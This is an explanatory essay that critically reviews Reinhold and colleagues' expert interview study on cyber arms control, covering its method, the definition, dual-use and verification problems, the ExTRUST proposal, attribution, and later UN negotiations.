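# Thomas Reinhold's expert interview study on the challenges for cyber arms control

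## What the study asked and how it was done

For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Thomas Reinhold, Helene Pleil and Christian Reuter interviewed ten experts about the obstacles to arms control in cyberspace and compared their answers with the published research. The study appeared in English in the *Zeitschrift für Außen- und Sicherheitspolitik*, a German journal of foreign and security policy (volume 16, issue 3, pages 289–310), and is also chapter 9 of Reinhold's doctoral dissertation.

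Reinhold wrote the dissertation under Reuter at the Technical University of Darmstadt, in the computer science department's chair for peace and security research. He joined the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt in 2023, according to the institute's staff page, *Dr Thomas Reinhold*. Pleil was a research associate at the Digital Society Institute of ESMT Berlin, a business school, when the school publicised the study in *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024).

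Reinhold and colleagues wanted to know what experts currently see as the challenges for cyber arms control, and how far these match the challenges in the literature. Researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from much the same difficulties. Maybaum and Tölle thought that cyber arms control would not be possible, while Denning, Altmann and several others thought it was urgently needed. States had got little further than declarations of intent and possible diplomatic responses to attacks. Reinhold and colleagues chose interviews because so little of the debate happens in public. They argue that much of the information is secret and that, even in parliaments, security policy is a matter for specialists.

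### Arms control and its vocabulary

Arms control means agreed limits on the development, possession, spread or use of weapons, meant to make war less likely or less destructive. It does not have to involve disarmament. Reinhold and Reuter (2024) point out in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* that a treaty can set a limit above what both sides currently own. Each side may then build up to that limit, and has less reason to fear that the other will later arm in secret.

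A ceiling of that sort requires something that can be counted. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that entered into force in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, capped each country's deployed strategic nuclear warheads at 1,550. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the two countries checked this limit. They exchanged lists of how many warheads sat on each missile. Inspectors could then pick one missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each protect one warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. The host country could cover the re-entry vehicles to protect secrets, but inspectors still had to be able to count them. The treaty allowed 18 inspections a year.

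A cyberweapon is software or code that someone uses to attack computer systems for military or state purposes. States have not agreed on a definition, and cyberspace has no obvious counterpart to the missile. Such code usually depends on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in hardware or software. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, also includes weaknesses in security procedures. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability.

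Something is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both defence and attack. Knowledge of a vulnerability is dual-use because it can help someone repair a system or break into it. Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it, as the inspectors did with the missiles. Attribution is the technical and political process of establishing who carried out a cyberattack.

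### From the literature to the interviews

Reinhold and colleagues began with a literature review and sorted their findings under five headings: the missing definition of a cyberweapon, dual use, verification, technological progress together with the role of the private sector, and political will, meaning states' readiness to accept binding limits. They do not describe how they searched, but they note in the discussion that much of the literature dates from 2001 to 2016 and that they used more frequently cited works. Selecting works this way is reasonable for finding the standard arguments, though it favours older ones.

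The interview guide came from the review. The interviews were semi-structured, which means the researcher works from a prepared list of questions but may reorder them or follow up on an answer. This keeps the interviews roughly comparable. The cyber part of the guide, which Reinhold and colleagues published in the journal's online appendix, consists of questions 7 to 10. Question 7 asks what the main challenges to a cyber arms control agreement are and, if the expert thinks an agreement is impossible, what problems prevent it. Question 8 asks whether methods from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, could work for cyberweapons. The same interviews were also used for a second project, which compared the two fields. The guide then asks who could control a cyber treaty and what technical and political difficulties would arise in transferring methods from the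 chemical field. A bonus question asks what has made it possible for states to have a common policy on chemical weapons.

A passage just before question 7 lists parallels between chemical weapons and cyberweapons: dual use, proliferation (the spread of weapons to new owners), the difficulty of defining the weapon, constant technological progress, and the strain on established methods of verification. The list covers four of the review's five headings, at least in part. If the interviewer read this passage aloud, the experts heard most of the expected answers before they were asked for the main challenges. The authors do not say whether that happened. The list does not include political will, so prompting is a weaker explanation for the weight the experts gave it, although question 10 explicitly asks about political challenges.

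The printed guide also contains a set of questions that the article never mentions. An introductory question and questions 1 to 6 come before the cyber questions and are about meaningful human control of autonomous military systems, meaning how far people must stay in charge of machines that can act on their own. In one of them, the interviewer asks the expert to assess a defence company's slogan. In question 5 the interviewer says that the questions are over, and in question 6 asks whom else to interview. The guide then starts again with chemical weapons and cyberweapons. Yet the opening remarks describe the guide as a shortened version containing only what concerns the cyber article, and the only other project they mention is the one on chemical weapons. Neither the article nor the appendix makes clear whether the ten experts answered the earlier set.

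For the interviews, the authors looked for researchers in arms control and cybersecurity and for people involved in the related policy processes. They judged expertise by a person's publications or by their own experience with that person. They interviewed ten experts from Germany, the United States and Switzerland, individually and online, in December 2021 and January 2022. They do not say how many came from each country, or how many came from research and how many from politics.

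They then transcribed the recordings in smoothed form, without pauses or gestures, because only the content mattered for their question, and removed names and institutions. The anonymity was meant to encourage candid conversation. But because the quotations in the article carry no labels, nobody outside the team can tell whether two of them come from the same person, or how many of the ten experts a phrase like "some experts" refers to.

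### Coding the transcripts

The authors analysed the transcripts using qualitative content analysis. Mayring (2019), in *Qualitative Content Analysis*, traces the method to a research project on unemployment at the end of the 1970s, whose roughly 600 interviews had produced too much text to handle case by case. The researcher draws up categories, or codes, and assigns passages of text to them. Each assignment requires interpretation, but written rules constrain it. Mayring wants each code to have a definition, a typical example, and a rule that distinguishes it from similar codes.

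Reinhold and colleagues derived 13 codes from the literature in advance and added six more during the coding for material that did not fit the first set. They left three of these codes unused because they turned out to be too broad. They worked in MAXQDA, a program for marking and sorting text. The coded passages ranged from a single word to a whole answer, and one passage could receive several codes.

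An example from the appendix shows how the coding works. One expert remarked that cyberweapons are "not tangible, physical, material systems that can be counted or weighed". The coder compares the remark with the descriptions of the codes and files it under "Verification – cyber domain", which covers every passage that treats verification as a challenge for arms control in cyberspace. The remark does not mention verification. The coder has inferred that inspectors cannot check cyberweapons the way they checked missiles under New START, because they cannot count them. Another coder might have filed it under the definition of the weapon, or under both. Once all ten transcripts are coded, the researcher can compare all the passages filed under verification.

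Unfortunately, the published coding table gives descriptions and sample quotations but no rules for telling similar codes apart. Reinhold and colleagues call the table a shortened version, yet it has 28 rows, more than the 19 codes mentioned in the methods section. Three rows are broad headings without a sample quotation, but that still leaves 25. Several of those concern chemical weapons. The table does not mark which codes came from the literature and which the authors added later.

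Because of the study's limited scope, Reinhold and colleagues did not have a second person code the same transcripts and compare the results, which is the usual way to check how much the coding depends on who does it. They also report that experts often paraphrased a challenge without naming it, and that the problem of definitions sometimes came up in answers about dual use. In such places the coder had to judge which obstacle to count. This hardly matters for the quotations, which readers can interpret for themselves, but it matters more for comparisons of how often each obstacle came up.

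### What ten interviews can carry

Reinhold and his coauthors call their sample rather small, but cite a study by Caine to support the view that ten interviews can still capture diverse opinions. By Mayring's stricter standard, samples of fewer than 30 people allow only exploratory statements, which suggest hypotheses for others to test.

In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five sets of online interviews with patients and health care providers and found that it took between 15 and 23 interviews for 90 per cent of all the codes to appear. This is a rough yardstick for interviews with arms control experts, because the codebooks in those five studies held between 200 and 657 codes, and codes appeared sooner when researchers fixed most of them beforehand and followed a more structured guide. Ten well-informed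 people may well have covered most of the topics under 19 broad codes. Reinhold and colleagues do not report at which interview the last new code appeared, which would have helped in judging this.

Even if the interviews identified most of the obstacles, they do not show how widely experts agree about them. The authors write that the results cannot be generalised and do not represent an expert consensus, and that prioritising the challenges would have required a questionnaire.

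The makeup of the group of ten experts also limits the findings. Most had a background in political science and only a few in science or technology. The authors concede that this may have led the experts to misjudge what is technically possible and to repeat pessimistic views about it. This matters a good deal because the study's main recommendation rests partly on the experts' belief that cyberweapons cannot be verified. More men than women took part, and everyone came from the Global North. No one from Russia or China was in the sample, so any comments on those two states' interests came from outsiders.

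The authors themselves raise the problem of circularity. Few people work on cyber arms control, and some interviewees had written parts of the literature under review (a footnote lists the works of J. Altmann, M. Hansel and K. Geers). The other researchers interviewed presumably knew that literature. The authors also drew their list of obstacles from this small body of writing, based their questions on that list, and sorted the answers mostly with codes from the same source, so some agreement between the experts and the literature was inevitable.

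Reinhold and his co-authors reply that the interviews raised a differentiated range of challenges and problems, which they believe helps to mitigate the threat. This is a fair answer to the suspicion that the experts merely recited what they had read, but it does little to support the comparison between the experts and the literature, because people can differ in emphasis and still draw on the same arguments. Marking the six codes added during the coding might have shown where the experts went beyond the literature. As things stand, differences between the experts and the literature are stronger evidence than agreement between them.

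The interviews took place before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The authors say in their introduction that it is unclear whether the war has changed the perceptions they recorded. One sample quotation in the appendix, on the role of non-state actors, refers to a problem "we are currently facing in the Ukraine conflict". This fits the interview dates the authors give, because Russia and Ukraine had been in conflict since 2014.

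## The technical obstacles the experts described

### What counts as a weapon

More than half of the ten experts told Reinhold and colleagues that cyber arms control lacks a definition of what it would control. Scholars had complained about this for years. The US Air Force, for example, defines a weapon as a device designed to kill, injure or disable people or to destroy or damage property. That definition covers missiles but not most malicious code, which rarely has physical effects. Arimatsu argued in 2012 that code becomes a weapon only in combination with a particular vulnerability and an intended effect. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether to regulate knowledge of the vulnerability, the exploit that gets an attacker in, or the payload that does the damage.

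One expert rejected the term "cyberweapon": "For me, there are no cyberweapons in that sense." This expert thought that a weapon has to use kinetic energy, whereas a cyberweapon is "just a script" that can at most set off a chain of events ending in physical harm. In another quotation, presumably from a different expert, the speaker acknowledges that such code acts on machines and not on people, but equates its effect with that of a conventional weapon when it sabotages critical infrastructure. The two views largely agree on what code can do but differ on whether causing harm indirectly makes it a weapon, which states could settle by agreement.

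Some experts concluded that the problem of definition is unsolvable, or at least unsolvable at present. Another thought a definition was possible but "extremely challenging", because a technical specification hardly shows "what is good and what is bad".

Defining a cyber weapon by its physical effects helps a lawyer judge an attack afterwards, but an arms inspector or export official would have to guess the effects of a file that nobody has used yet. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations that independent researchers wrote for a NATO-affiliated centre, takes roughly this approach. It compares the effects of malicious code with those of physical weapons, such as death, injury or damage to objects. But the effect of a file depends on the machine it reaches. If the machine's owner has repaired the flaw it exploits, the file does nothing. On a controller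 in a power station it might cause a blackout, and the harm might spread to systems that the attacker never considered. The official would therefore have to guess where the file is going. Using the intended effect instead would require guessing what the developer had in mind.

### One exploit, three uses

Suppose a government has an exploit for a flaw in a remote-access program that ministries and power companies around the world use. Its security staff can run the exploit against the government's own network to see whether an attacker could get in. Its intelligence service can use it to enter a foreign ministry's network and copy documents, and its armed forces can use it to enter a foreign power station's network and shut the station down. The exploit is the same in all three cases, and only the target network and what the intruder does there differ.

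The experts described this overlap much as the literature does. One said that defenders need "sort of the same techniques" as attackers. Another said that even knowledge about an exploit can become a weapon or just a helpful tool. Reinhold and colleagues report no disagreement about this.

Dual use is an old problem in arms control, but civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for software. Reinhold (2023), in *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace*, the dissertation that also contains the interview study, explains that regulators of chemical, biological and nuclear goods can look at quantities, special equipment or delivery systems, whereas civilian and military users of software need the same things in the same amounts. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list of sensitive goods. They defined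 it as software designed to avoid detection or defeat protective measures, and to extract data or change how a program runs. This definition fits an exploit that gets past a network's defences, whatever its purpose. Many critics feared that strict enforcement would hamper legitimate security research.

Some experts thought the overlap with espionage was an especially serious problem, and the power station example supports their view. Security staff are fairly easy to distinguish from attackers by looking beyond the code, because they have the network owner's permission and normally want the manufacturer to repair the flaw. Spies and saboteurs both break in without permission, hide, and need the flaw to stay open. Someone who discovered intruders in the power station's network could not tell whether they had come to read files or switch off the turbines, and the intruders' own government might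 not yet have decided which it wanted.

The law does not help much here because, as Lewis noted in 2010, states do not generally regard espionage as an act of war. Banning the exploit would take away a tool that intelligence services already use and that governments consider largely legitimate, but exempting espionage from the ban would still let saboteurs prepare everything except the last step of an attack.

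### What an inspector could check

Most of the literature treats verification as one of the central difficulties. States cannot limit the number or location of cyberweapons the way they did with missiles, and Maybaum and Tölle thought inspectors and sensors could hardly detect them. Dunn added that a state could keep copies in countries outside the treaty. An expert from a political institution said people constantly raise this objection to arms control proposals: "we can't verify this, so it's not going to do any good".

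The interviewees gave much the same reasons. Anyone can copy code and send it around the world for free. Deleting it proves little, because another copy probably exists on a backup system or somewhere on the internet. Attackers also cannot be sure that others will not reuse their code. Reinhold adds a difficulty that the experts do not mention in the published quotations. People can hide encrypted data in what looks like free space on a disk, and only someone with the right software and password can find it.

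One expert contrasted cyber weapons with chemical weapons. A military chemical programme needs large plants and has to produce hundreds or thousands of tons, while for a cyber programme "it could literally be one laptop". A laptop is enough to store an exploit and often to launch it, but the comparison is less convincing for a tool that has to damage a particular industrial plant. Reinhold and Reuter judged that the developers of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably had a dedicated facility for testing it. Inspectors could at least look for a facility of that kind.

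Suppose inspectors find the remote-access exploit on a laptop at a military base. To report a violation, they need a definition that makes the exploit a weapon, and none exists. If the treaty bans only certain uses, they need to know what the base wanted the exploit for, and they cannot learn that from the code. The officers can say they were testing their own network. Even with perfect access to every computer, verification would therefore still depend partly on solving the problems of definition and dual use.

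To search for code, inspectors would have to examine military computers closely, which would show them how the state protects its networks and where the gaps are. The experts expected states to refuse such access for fear that others would use this knowledge to spy on them. Denning had predicted in 2001 that few states, if any, would accept so much interference. Studying a network's defences may teach an inspector exactly how to get in, whereas counting warheads under a cover reveals rather little about how to defeat them.

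### Changing tools and private owners

Denning and Dunn also warned that attack tools change too quickly for anyone to monitor compliance. The experts agreed, and one doubted that arms control could make much progress while the technology was still developing rapidly and nobody could foresee where it would go. Developers adapt code to each target, so the next cyberweapon will always differ somewhat from the last. Lists of controlled items would therefore work less well for code than for chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of substances, sorted by how dangerous they are. If states drew up a list of forbidden code, the owners of the remote-access exploit could rewrite a few lines so that it no longer matched its entry.

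But the pace is uneven. Reinhold and Reuter (2021), in *Towards a Cyber Weapons Assessment Model*, cite research by Ablon and Bogart finding that a vulnerability can remain usable for nearly seven years before someone detects and closes it. They also cite industry reports that most detected attacks relied on publicly known flaws the victims had not repaired. Developers build tools from modules and reuse the parts that still work. A rule about how states treat the flaws they find would have longer to take effect than a rule about a particular piece of code, which would date quickly. Geers (2010) also thought that further research might solve the technical difficulties.

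Private companies complicate arms control because they own most of the infrastructure that malicious code travels through and hold most of the knowledge about vulnerabilities and current threats. One expert wanted telecommunications providers and security companies to take part in any verification system. In the example, the company that makes the remote-access program can end all three uses with a single update if it learns of the flaw, but it would not be a party to the treaty. It would also bear some of the costs, and Denning warned early on that controls could burden industry with expense and bureaucracy.

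The experts who discussed the private sector were mainly from political institutions, perhaps because they think more about who would have to carry out an agreement. But Reinhold and colleagues do not say how many of the ten experts worked in such institutions, so the pattern may reflect the views of only two or three people.

### Classifying malware before anyone uses it

Reinhold suggests that some experts' limited technical knowledge may have led to errors, including the belief that cyberweapons can't be defined. He had a stake in this question because he had already published a method for identifying cyberweapons.

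Reinhold and Reuter modeled this method on export control. A manufacturer who wants to export a sensitive product must give the authorities its technical details, which officials compare with agreed thresholds. For software, officials would start from documentation, source code samples or the finished program. They would then assess 16 features, ranging from how the developers built the tool to how far its effects could spread. For example, they would check whether the developers tailored the code to a particular target, whether they tested it in a special facility, and whether an operator can stop it from spreading. Officials would answer each question with yes, no, partially or unknown.

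The officials use these answers to place the tool on seven scales. One runs from code that spreads at random to code that makes its way to a chosen target. Another concerns how rare the exploited flaws are. The procedure does not produce a score, so the officials must judge by the overall pattern. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that the result cannot be clear-cut and is meant to support case-by-case decisions.

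Reinhold and Reuter tried the method on three known pieces of malware: Stuxnet, TRITON and Emotet. Stuxnet came to light at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2010. Attackers used TRITON, also known as TRISIS, in 2017 to tamper with the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. For both, nearly all the answers to the method's questions were "yes" or "partially", and they classified both as cyberweapons. They did not classify Emotet as one. Its operators spread it through infected emails to as many computers as possible and sold access to those computers.

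Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that this is more an illustration than a test. They chose cases whose public verdict was already known. They also took their information from reports that analysts wrote after the attacks, though they say they used only details that an export authority could have obtained beforehand.

The bigger weakness is the standard Reinhold and Reuter applied. For the final verdict they adapted the Tallinn Manual's definition, which covers tools capable of causing injury, death or damage by their design, use or intended use. They narrowed this to the tool's own technical capability. They acknowledge that Emotet can also cause damage, but it does not meet their standard because nobody aimed it at a chosen system. They expect the same to hold for NotPetya, malware that caused commercial damage, including at industrial facilities in the United States. A treaty based on this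 method would leave out indiscriminate tools while covering precise ones, which is an odd result for an agreement meant to make war less destructive.

Espionage also remains a problem. If the intelligence service builds the remote-access exploit into a spying tool, it will tailor the tool to its target, hide it carefully and control it by hand. Many of the answers would then be the same as for TRITON. The main difference would be the payload, which the operators of a modular tool can replace later. The files may also be hard to obtain, because an export authority can demand them from a company that needs a licence, but not from a foreign army.

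The experts who thought a definition impossible were therefore too pessimistic if they meant a usable procedure for judging individual tools, but they may still be right about a line that states could write into a treaty. Reinhold and Reuter themselves expect states to draw the line in different places as long as no binding international rule exists.

### Retiring exploits that several states hold

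*ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kühn, Günther and colleagues, 2023) avoids having to define a weapon by dealing with vulnerabilities and exploits directly. It proposes a system that would let states compare their secret collections and find out which flaws they have in common, without revealing the rest. If a rival knows about the same flaw, the rival has probably protected its own systems, so the exploit has lost much of its value, while the flaw still endangers the state's own computers. The proposal therefore relies on self-interest, because the state has a good reason to report the flaw to the manufacturer.

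Each state first describes the software flaws it knows of in a standard form, listing the affected product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. A computer turns each description into a hash, a string of fixed length that does not openly show the description. Identical descriptions produce identical hashes, so the states can look for matches.

However, states cannot simply show one another the hashes. The researchers' first prototype used a blockchain, a shared record that every participant has a copy of. They found that a dishonest state could generate plausible descriptions, hash them and compare them with its own copy of the record without anyone noticing. Their final design uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties calculate a joint result without seeing one another's inputs.

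Along with each hash, a state enters two random keys. The calculation returns one key if another state has entered the same hash, and the other if none has. Everyone sees the returned keys in shuffled order, but only the state that created a key knows which flaw it belongs to. That state learns whether another state holds the flaw, but not which one. Dummy entries hide how many flaws each state holds.

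The researchers estimated the running time by timing a random calculation of the same size. It took about 31 minutes for five states with up to 500 flaws each, and 492 minutes (just over eight hours) for 15 states with up to 1,000 each. Although slow for a computer, this is quick for arms control, and the researchers have daily or weekly runs in mind.

If two governments hold the remote-access exploit, each receives a match. If either reports the flaw, the manufacturer can repair it, and the exploit stops working on every system that installs the update. That protects the power station but also ends the spying on the ministry. The system does not require a government to accept this loss, so it may keep quiet and hope the other does the same.

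Two teams might also describe the same flaw differently, a problem the researchers leave for future work. A more detailed description makes the system miss more genuine matches, while a vaguer one makes it match different flaws. The researchers prefer missed matches, since false ones would soon discourage states. The calculation cannot distinguish a flaw that a state really holds from a clever guess, so a state could enter guesses to find out what others know. It could also leave out its best exploits. Exploits that only one state holds never produce a match, although these are the ones it has most reason to keep.

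## State interest, attribution and the case for regulating behaviour

### What states would have to give up

A government with useful exploits might not want a treaty even if engineers solved every technical problem. The experts told Reinhold and colleagues that states are only beginning to find out what cyber tools can do for them, and one described states as "still in the exploration mode". Governments do not want to give up tools that may prove valuable later, and they expect rivals to sign and then cheat. They also use the same tools for espionage. The authors add that companies trading in knowledge of vulnerabilities are growing and that their main customers are state agencies.

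Political will depends partly on verification because governments fear that their rivals will cheat. Signing a treaty would be less risky if they could check on those rivals, but the experts also expected governments to refuse the necessary inspections. A state that would prefer mutual restraint might therefore still stay out of a treaty. Better inspections would not, however, persuade a government that simply wants to keep its cyber tools.

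The literature gives further reasons for states' reluctance. Litwak and King thought that authoritarian states such as Russia and China might want to keep patriotic hackers as a political tool. Denning and others expected states to worry about the effect on their defences, because defenders have to study methods of attack. Arimatsu doubted that policing a global ban would be worth the cost.

The experts gave political will more weight than the literature did. In 2010, Geers thought the cyber threat, including the danger from terrorists, was strong enough to build a political consensus. The authors infer that the climate for international cooperation has worsened since then. That is plausible, though a group of mostly political scientists may also be more inclined to look for political causes.

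### How much the ranking can bear

Reinhold and colleagues report that they coded political obstacles and the lack of definitions "much more frequently" than other challenges, and they call these two particularly central. They give no counts, and their caveat about prioritising the challenges applies here.

The number of coded passages is a poor measure of importance. An expert who keeps returning to one topic can add as many passages as several experts who each mention it once. The codes also differ in breadth. In the coding table, Reinhold and colleagues assign passages on "different political aspects or challenges" to a single code, while proliferation, technological progress and the private sector each have their own, so the broad political code was likely to collect more passages.

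The article reports roughly what share of the experts cited the missing definition, but not what share cited political will. One expert considered definitions and verification the most central problem, while another focused on political will. ESMT Berlin's press summary of the main challenges put rapid technological progress first. The interviews support the claim that these experts saw state interest as a major obstacle, but not the claim that it outranks verification or dual use.

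The study also divides the obstacles into structural challenges, which arise from how cyberspace is built, and procedural challenges, which appear when states put an agreement into practice. It bases this division on when the topics came up in the interviews. Experts often mentioned definitions and political will when asked about the main challenges, whereas verification and dual use came up when the conversation turned to implementation. But the interview guide followed the same order, and its questions about implementation mentioned verification, so the division may partly reflect the questions.

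The division also fits the obstacles badly. Code is dual-use whether or not anyone is negotiating, but a government's reluctance to sign is not a property of any network. The division is more useful in the study's discussion of which procedural problems technical research could solve, because research can improve verification but cannot make a government want a treaty.

### From obstacles to a rule about behaviour

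Reinhold and colleagues conclude that states should regulate behaviour and its outcomes. Such rules forbid certain acts or effects, whatever tool someone uses. The authors do not number the steps of their argument, but it rests on four claims:

1. Technical features do not allow anyone to define cyberweapons or separate them from other software.
2. Checking who possesses them would require inspections so intrusive that states would refuse.
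3. A treaty can name harmful acts and effects without naming the tool.
4. Other states can find out who broke the rules.

A treaty could, for example, forbid shutting down civilian power stations. The ban would apply whether the attacker used an exploit, a stolen password or a tool that doesn't exist yet. Roßner had criticised existing treaties because many describe the technical characteristics of particular weapons and so miss new ones. A rule about behaviour avoids this problem and can be applied without searching military computers. Governments would also have less reason to refuse it, because they could keep testing their own networks and, unless the treaty said otherwise, keep spying.

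The disadvantage of regulating behaviour is the loss of warning. Inspectors who count missiles can discover a violation before anyone launches one. If a treaty bans only causing a blackout, no violation occurs until the power fails, and malware hidden in the grid for later use remains legal. In *Global Cyber Security* in January, Meyer (2026) described the placing of malware in rivals' power grids, transport controls and water systems as evidently widespread.

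The drafters could instead forbid entering such networks at all. Investigators would then not have to decide whether an intruder was a spy or a saboteur. One interviewee suggested something similar, an agreement among the states with such capabilities on "what targets are acceptable and what targets are not". This looks more workable than a rule about purposes, although intelligence services would lose access to some targets.

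States would still have to agree on which effects count. In a July 2026 debate recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Costa Rica said that physical damage, loss of functionality and interference with inherently governmental functions can make an operation legally significant. A treaty would need thresholds, such as how long a power station must be down to count. Diplomats can negotiate thresholds more easily than a definition of malicious code.

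### The general purpose criterion

The interviewers offered the experts a model from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under its general purpose criterion, a chemical's intended purpose decides whether the treaty prohibits it. For example, chlorine is legal for treating drinking water but is a chemical weapon if an army stores it to gas people. According to the interview guide, the Convention specifies the purposes it allows rather than the purposes of chemical weapons. The rule can therefore cover a new substance before anyone adds it to a list.

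One expert saw no other way to write prohibitions for cyberspace, but added that purpose is "always very difficult to determine". Another wanted to carry over the principle of "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation". The question encouraged such answers, because the interviewer called the criterion the heart of the Convention and offered the difficulty of defining cyberweapons as a reason to consider it. Because the experts were reacting to a proposal, their answers are weaker support for it than if they had suggested it themselves.

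The Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion covers possession as well as use, so a government violates the treaty by storing chlorine for a prohibited purpose, even if it never uses it. Reinhold and colleagues' proposal to regulate behaviour is somewhat different because it would mainly prohibit uses. Applying the criterion to the possession of exploits would bring back the problem of proving what they are for.

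Biological weapons raise a similar problem. *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, a 2024 case study by the Stimson Center, a US think tank, notes that research on a biological weapon is practically identical to research on protecting against it, and that existing verification instruments cannot establish the intention behind the research.

Rules based on intent can still work in the narrower setting of export controls, because exporters answer to their own governments. After security researchers protested against the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software, its members added exemptions in 2016 and 2017 for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. The Stimson Center describes these exemptions as based on the user's intent.

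### Who did it?

A ban on certain acts is of little use if nobody can identify who committed them. One interviewee thought the general purpose criterion could not work "without being able to find out who the perpetrators are". Another said verification would require a globally recognised attribution mechanism.

The authors treat attribution inconsistently. They list it among the obstacles in the abstract and give it a separate code in the coding table, with a quotation from an expert who calls it "very difficult", but it has no heading in the literature review or the findings. In the discussion, they say that attribution seemed a much bigger problem about ten years earlier, perhaps an unsolvable one, but now happens regularly. They conclude that attacks "have often been reliably attributed" and that the technical challenges have been overcome.

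They cite no cases or studies for this. Governments often name a culprit, but that does not show how often they are right or how many attacks they leave unexplained. An accusation that convinces the victim's allies may not convince the other parties to a treaty.

Costa Rica called for states to distinguish between technical, political and legal attribution. Roughly, technical attribution links an attack to particular machines or people, political attribution is a government's decision to blame someone, and legal attribution establishes that a state is responsible under international law. If investigators trace a blackout to a group of hackers, they may still be unable to show that a government directed it. According to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), states at the July 2026 meeting complained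 that others use proxies so that they can plausibly deny involvement.

A treaty with penalties needs legal attribution, which better forensics only partly provides. Reinhold seems to regard attribution as less settled than the article suggests. His dissertation contains a method that a state could use to show plausibly that it was not involved in an attack. Such a method would have little use if accusations were normally beyond dispute.

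Reinhold and colleagues recognise that attribution takes more than forensic skill, and they recommend an independent and credible mechanism for it. One interviewee wanted such a body to have technical and political credibility. Another thought that creating a verification body was "more a question of political will today". The case for regulating behaviour therefore depends on overcoming a lack of political will, the obstacle it was least able to remove. The Stimson Center mentions a proposal for a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of non-governmental experts, which has not gained much political support.

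### Criminals, stockpiles and the wait for a treaty

An agreement between states does not directly bind criminals or hacktivists. Reinhold and colleagues accept this and point to national laws, police work and due diligence (the principle that states should not knowingly let others launch attacks from their territory). Citing Lewis (2013), they also reply that states are the main danger, because it is mainly states that have the capabilities and resources for large-scale attacks.

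That reply has become weaker. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states agreed that some non-state actors had shown capabilities "previously only available to States". UNIDIR reports that in July 2026 several governments said AI was automating the discovery of vulnerabilities and making attacks easier for those with few resources. AI helps states too, so they may well remain the main source of large attacks, but a lack of skilled staff now limits other attackers less than it did.

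The study does not discuss what would happen to existing stockpiles of exploits. A ban on certain uses would let governments keep collecting exploits, and the flaws they rely on would stay unpatched on everyone's computers. States would still have reason to fear a surprise attack. ExTRUST, the system for comparing secret collections, could remove some of the exploits that several states hold, so it would usefully complement rules about behaviour.

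Reinhold and colleagues also mention a possible legal vacuum between the negotiation of an agreement and its entry into force. They respond only with the general point that an agreement would still improve security. The worry seems exaggerated, because states have repeatedly affirmed that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, and it would still apply while they negotiated.

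The study acknowledges that it has no remedy for missing political will. One expert thought only non-binding norms were possible for now. The experts assumed that a devastating attack would make states more willing to agree, and one thought that massive harm to civilians might become a "formative event". Roßner had criticised arms control for often arriving only after a weapon has done major damage, and waiting for a catastrophe would repeat that mistake.

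### What the UN has agreed since

The authors urge states to turn the UN's work into binding rules, "as unrealistic as this may sound". That work began in small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE), which usually had 15 to 20 members and met behind closed doors. The 2015 group agreed on 11 voluntary norms. According to Meyer, these include not targeting critical civilian infrastructure, not attacking the teams that respond to computer emergencies, and not using proxies. The discussion later continued in open-ended working groups (OEWG), which any UN member could join.

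These norms already regulate behaviour, as Reinhold and colleagues acknowledge, so the UN had adopted the form of rule they recommend eight years before their article appeared. The norms lack legal force and a way to deal with violations, and Meyer says that states have frequently ignored them.

The second working group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. States reaffirmed the 11 norms as voluntary and non-binding, added no new ones, and left open how exactly international law applies to cyber operations. They agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The UN General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16 and asked for support to get the forum running from 2026.

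The dispute over binding rules continued in the new UN Global Mechanism on ICT security. At the organisational session in March 2026, Russia insisted that states take all decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. In July, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The European Union replied, in effect, that existing international law is adequate. The Pacific Islands Forum warned against moving too quickly.

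Kiribati, one of its members, explained that its delegation of three people had already spent three years negotiating a convention on cybercrime, after which its networks were no better defended. It said it does not oppose discussing new law, but wants help understanding existing law first.

"Political will" includes agreement on what a treaty should forbid, as well as readiness to be bound by one. Litwak and King doubted that Russia would give up patriotic hackers, yet Russia is asking for binding rules. Its 2018 draft resolution stressed a state's right to examine and regulate information on its part of the internet, while a rival US draft warned against new claims to sovereignty that would conflict with free speech. Many governments have not even published how they interpret existing law. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*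 that only 37 states had done so by October 2026. The EU counted over 100 by including the joint positions of the EU and the African Union.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* expects the forum to make progress on implementing existing norms rather than on treaties, because the consensus rule gives every state a veto. One likely task is to improve the directory of contacts that states can use during an incident. Meyer would also like states to review one another's compliance, an idea from ICT4Peace, the Swiss organisation he advises. These reviews would not require code inspections or a treaty, but they could not settle who was behind a disputed attack.

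Reinhold and colleagues also want future research to pay more attention to technology and to include policymakers and private companies. The UN has had trouble bringing in such outside expertise. States blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part in the Global Mechanism, and a single objection, without reasons, was enough to block an applicant. Two thematic groups, which are supposed to make more use of outside experts, are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

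### How others have used the study

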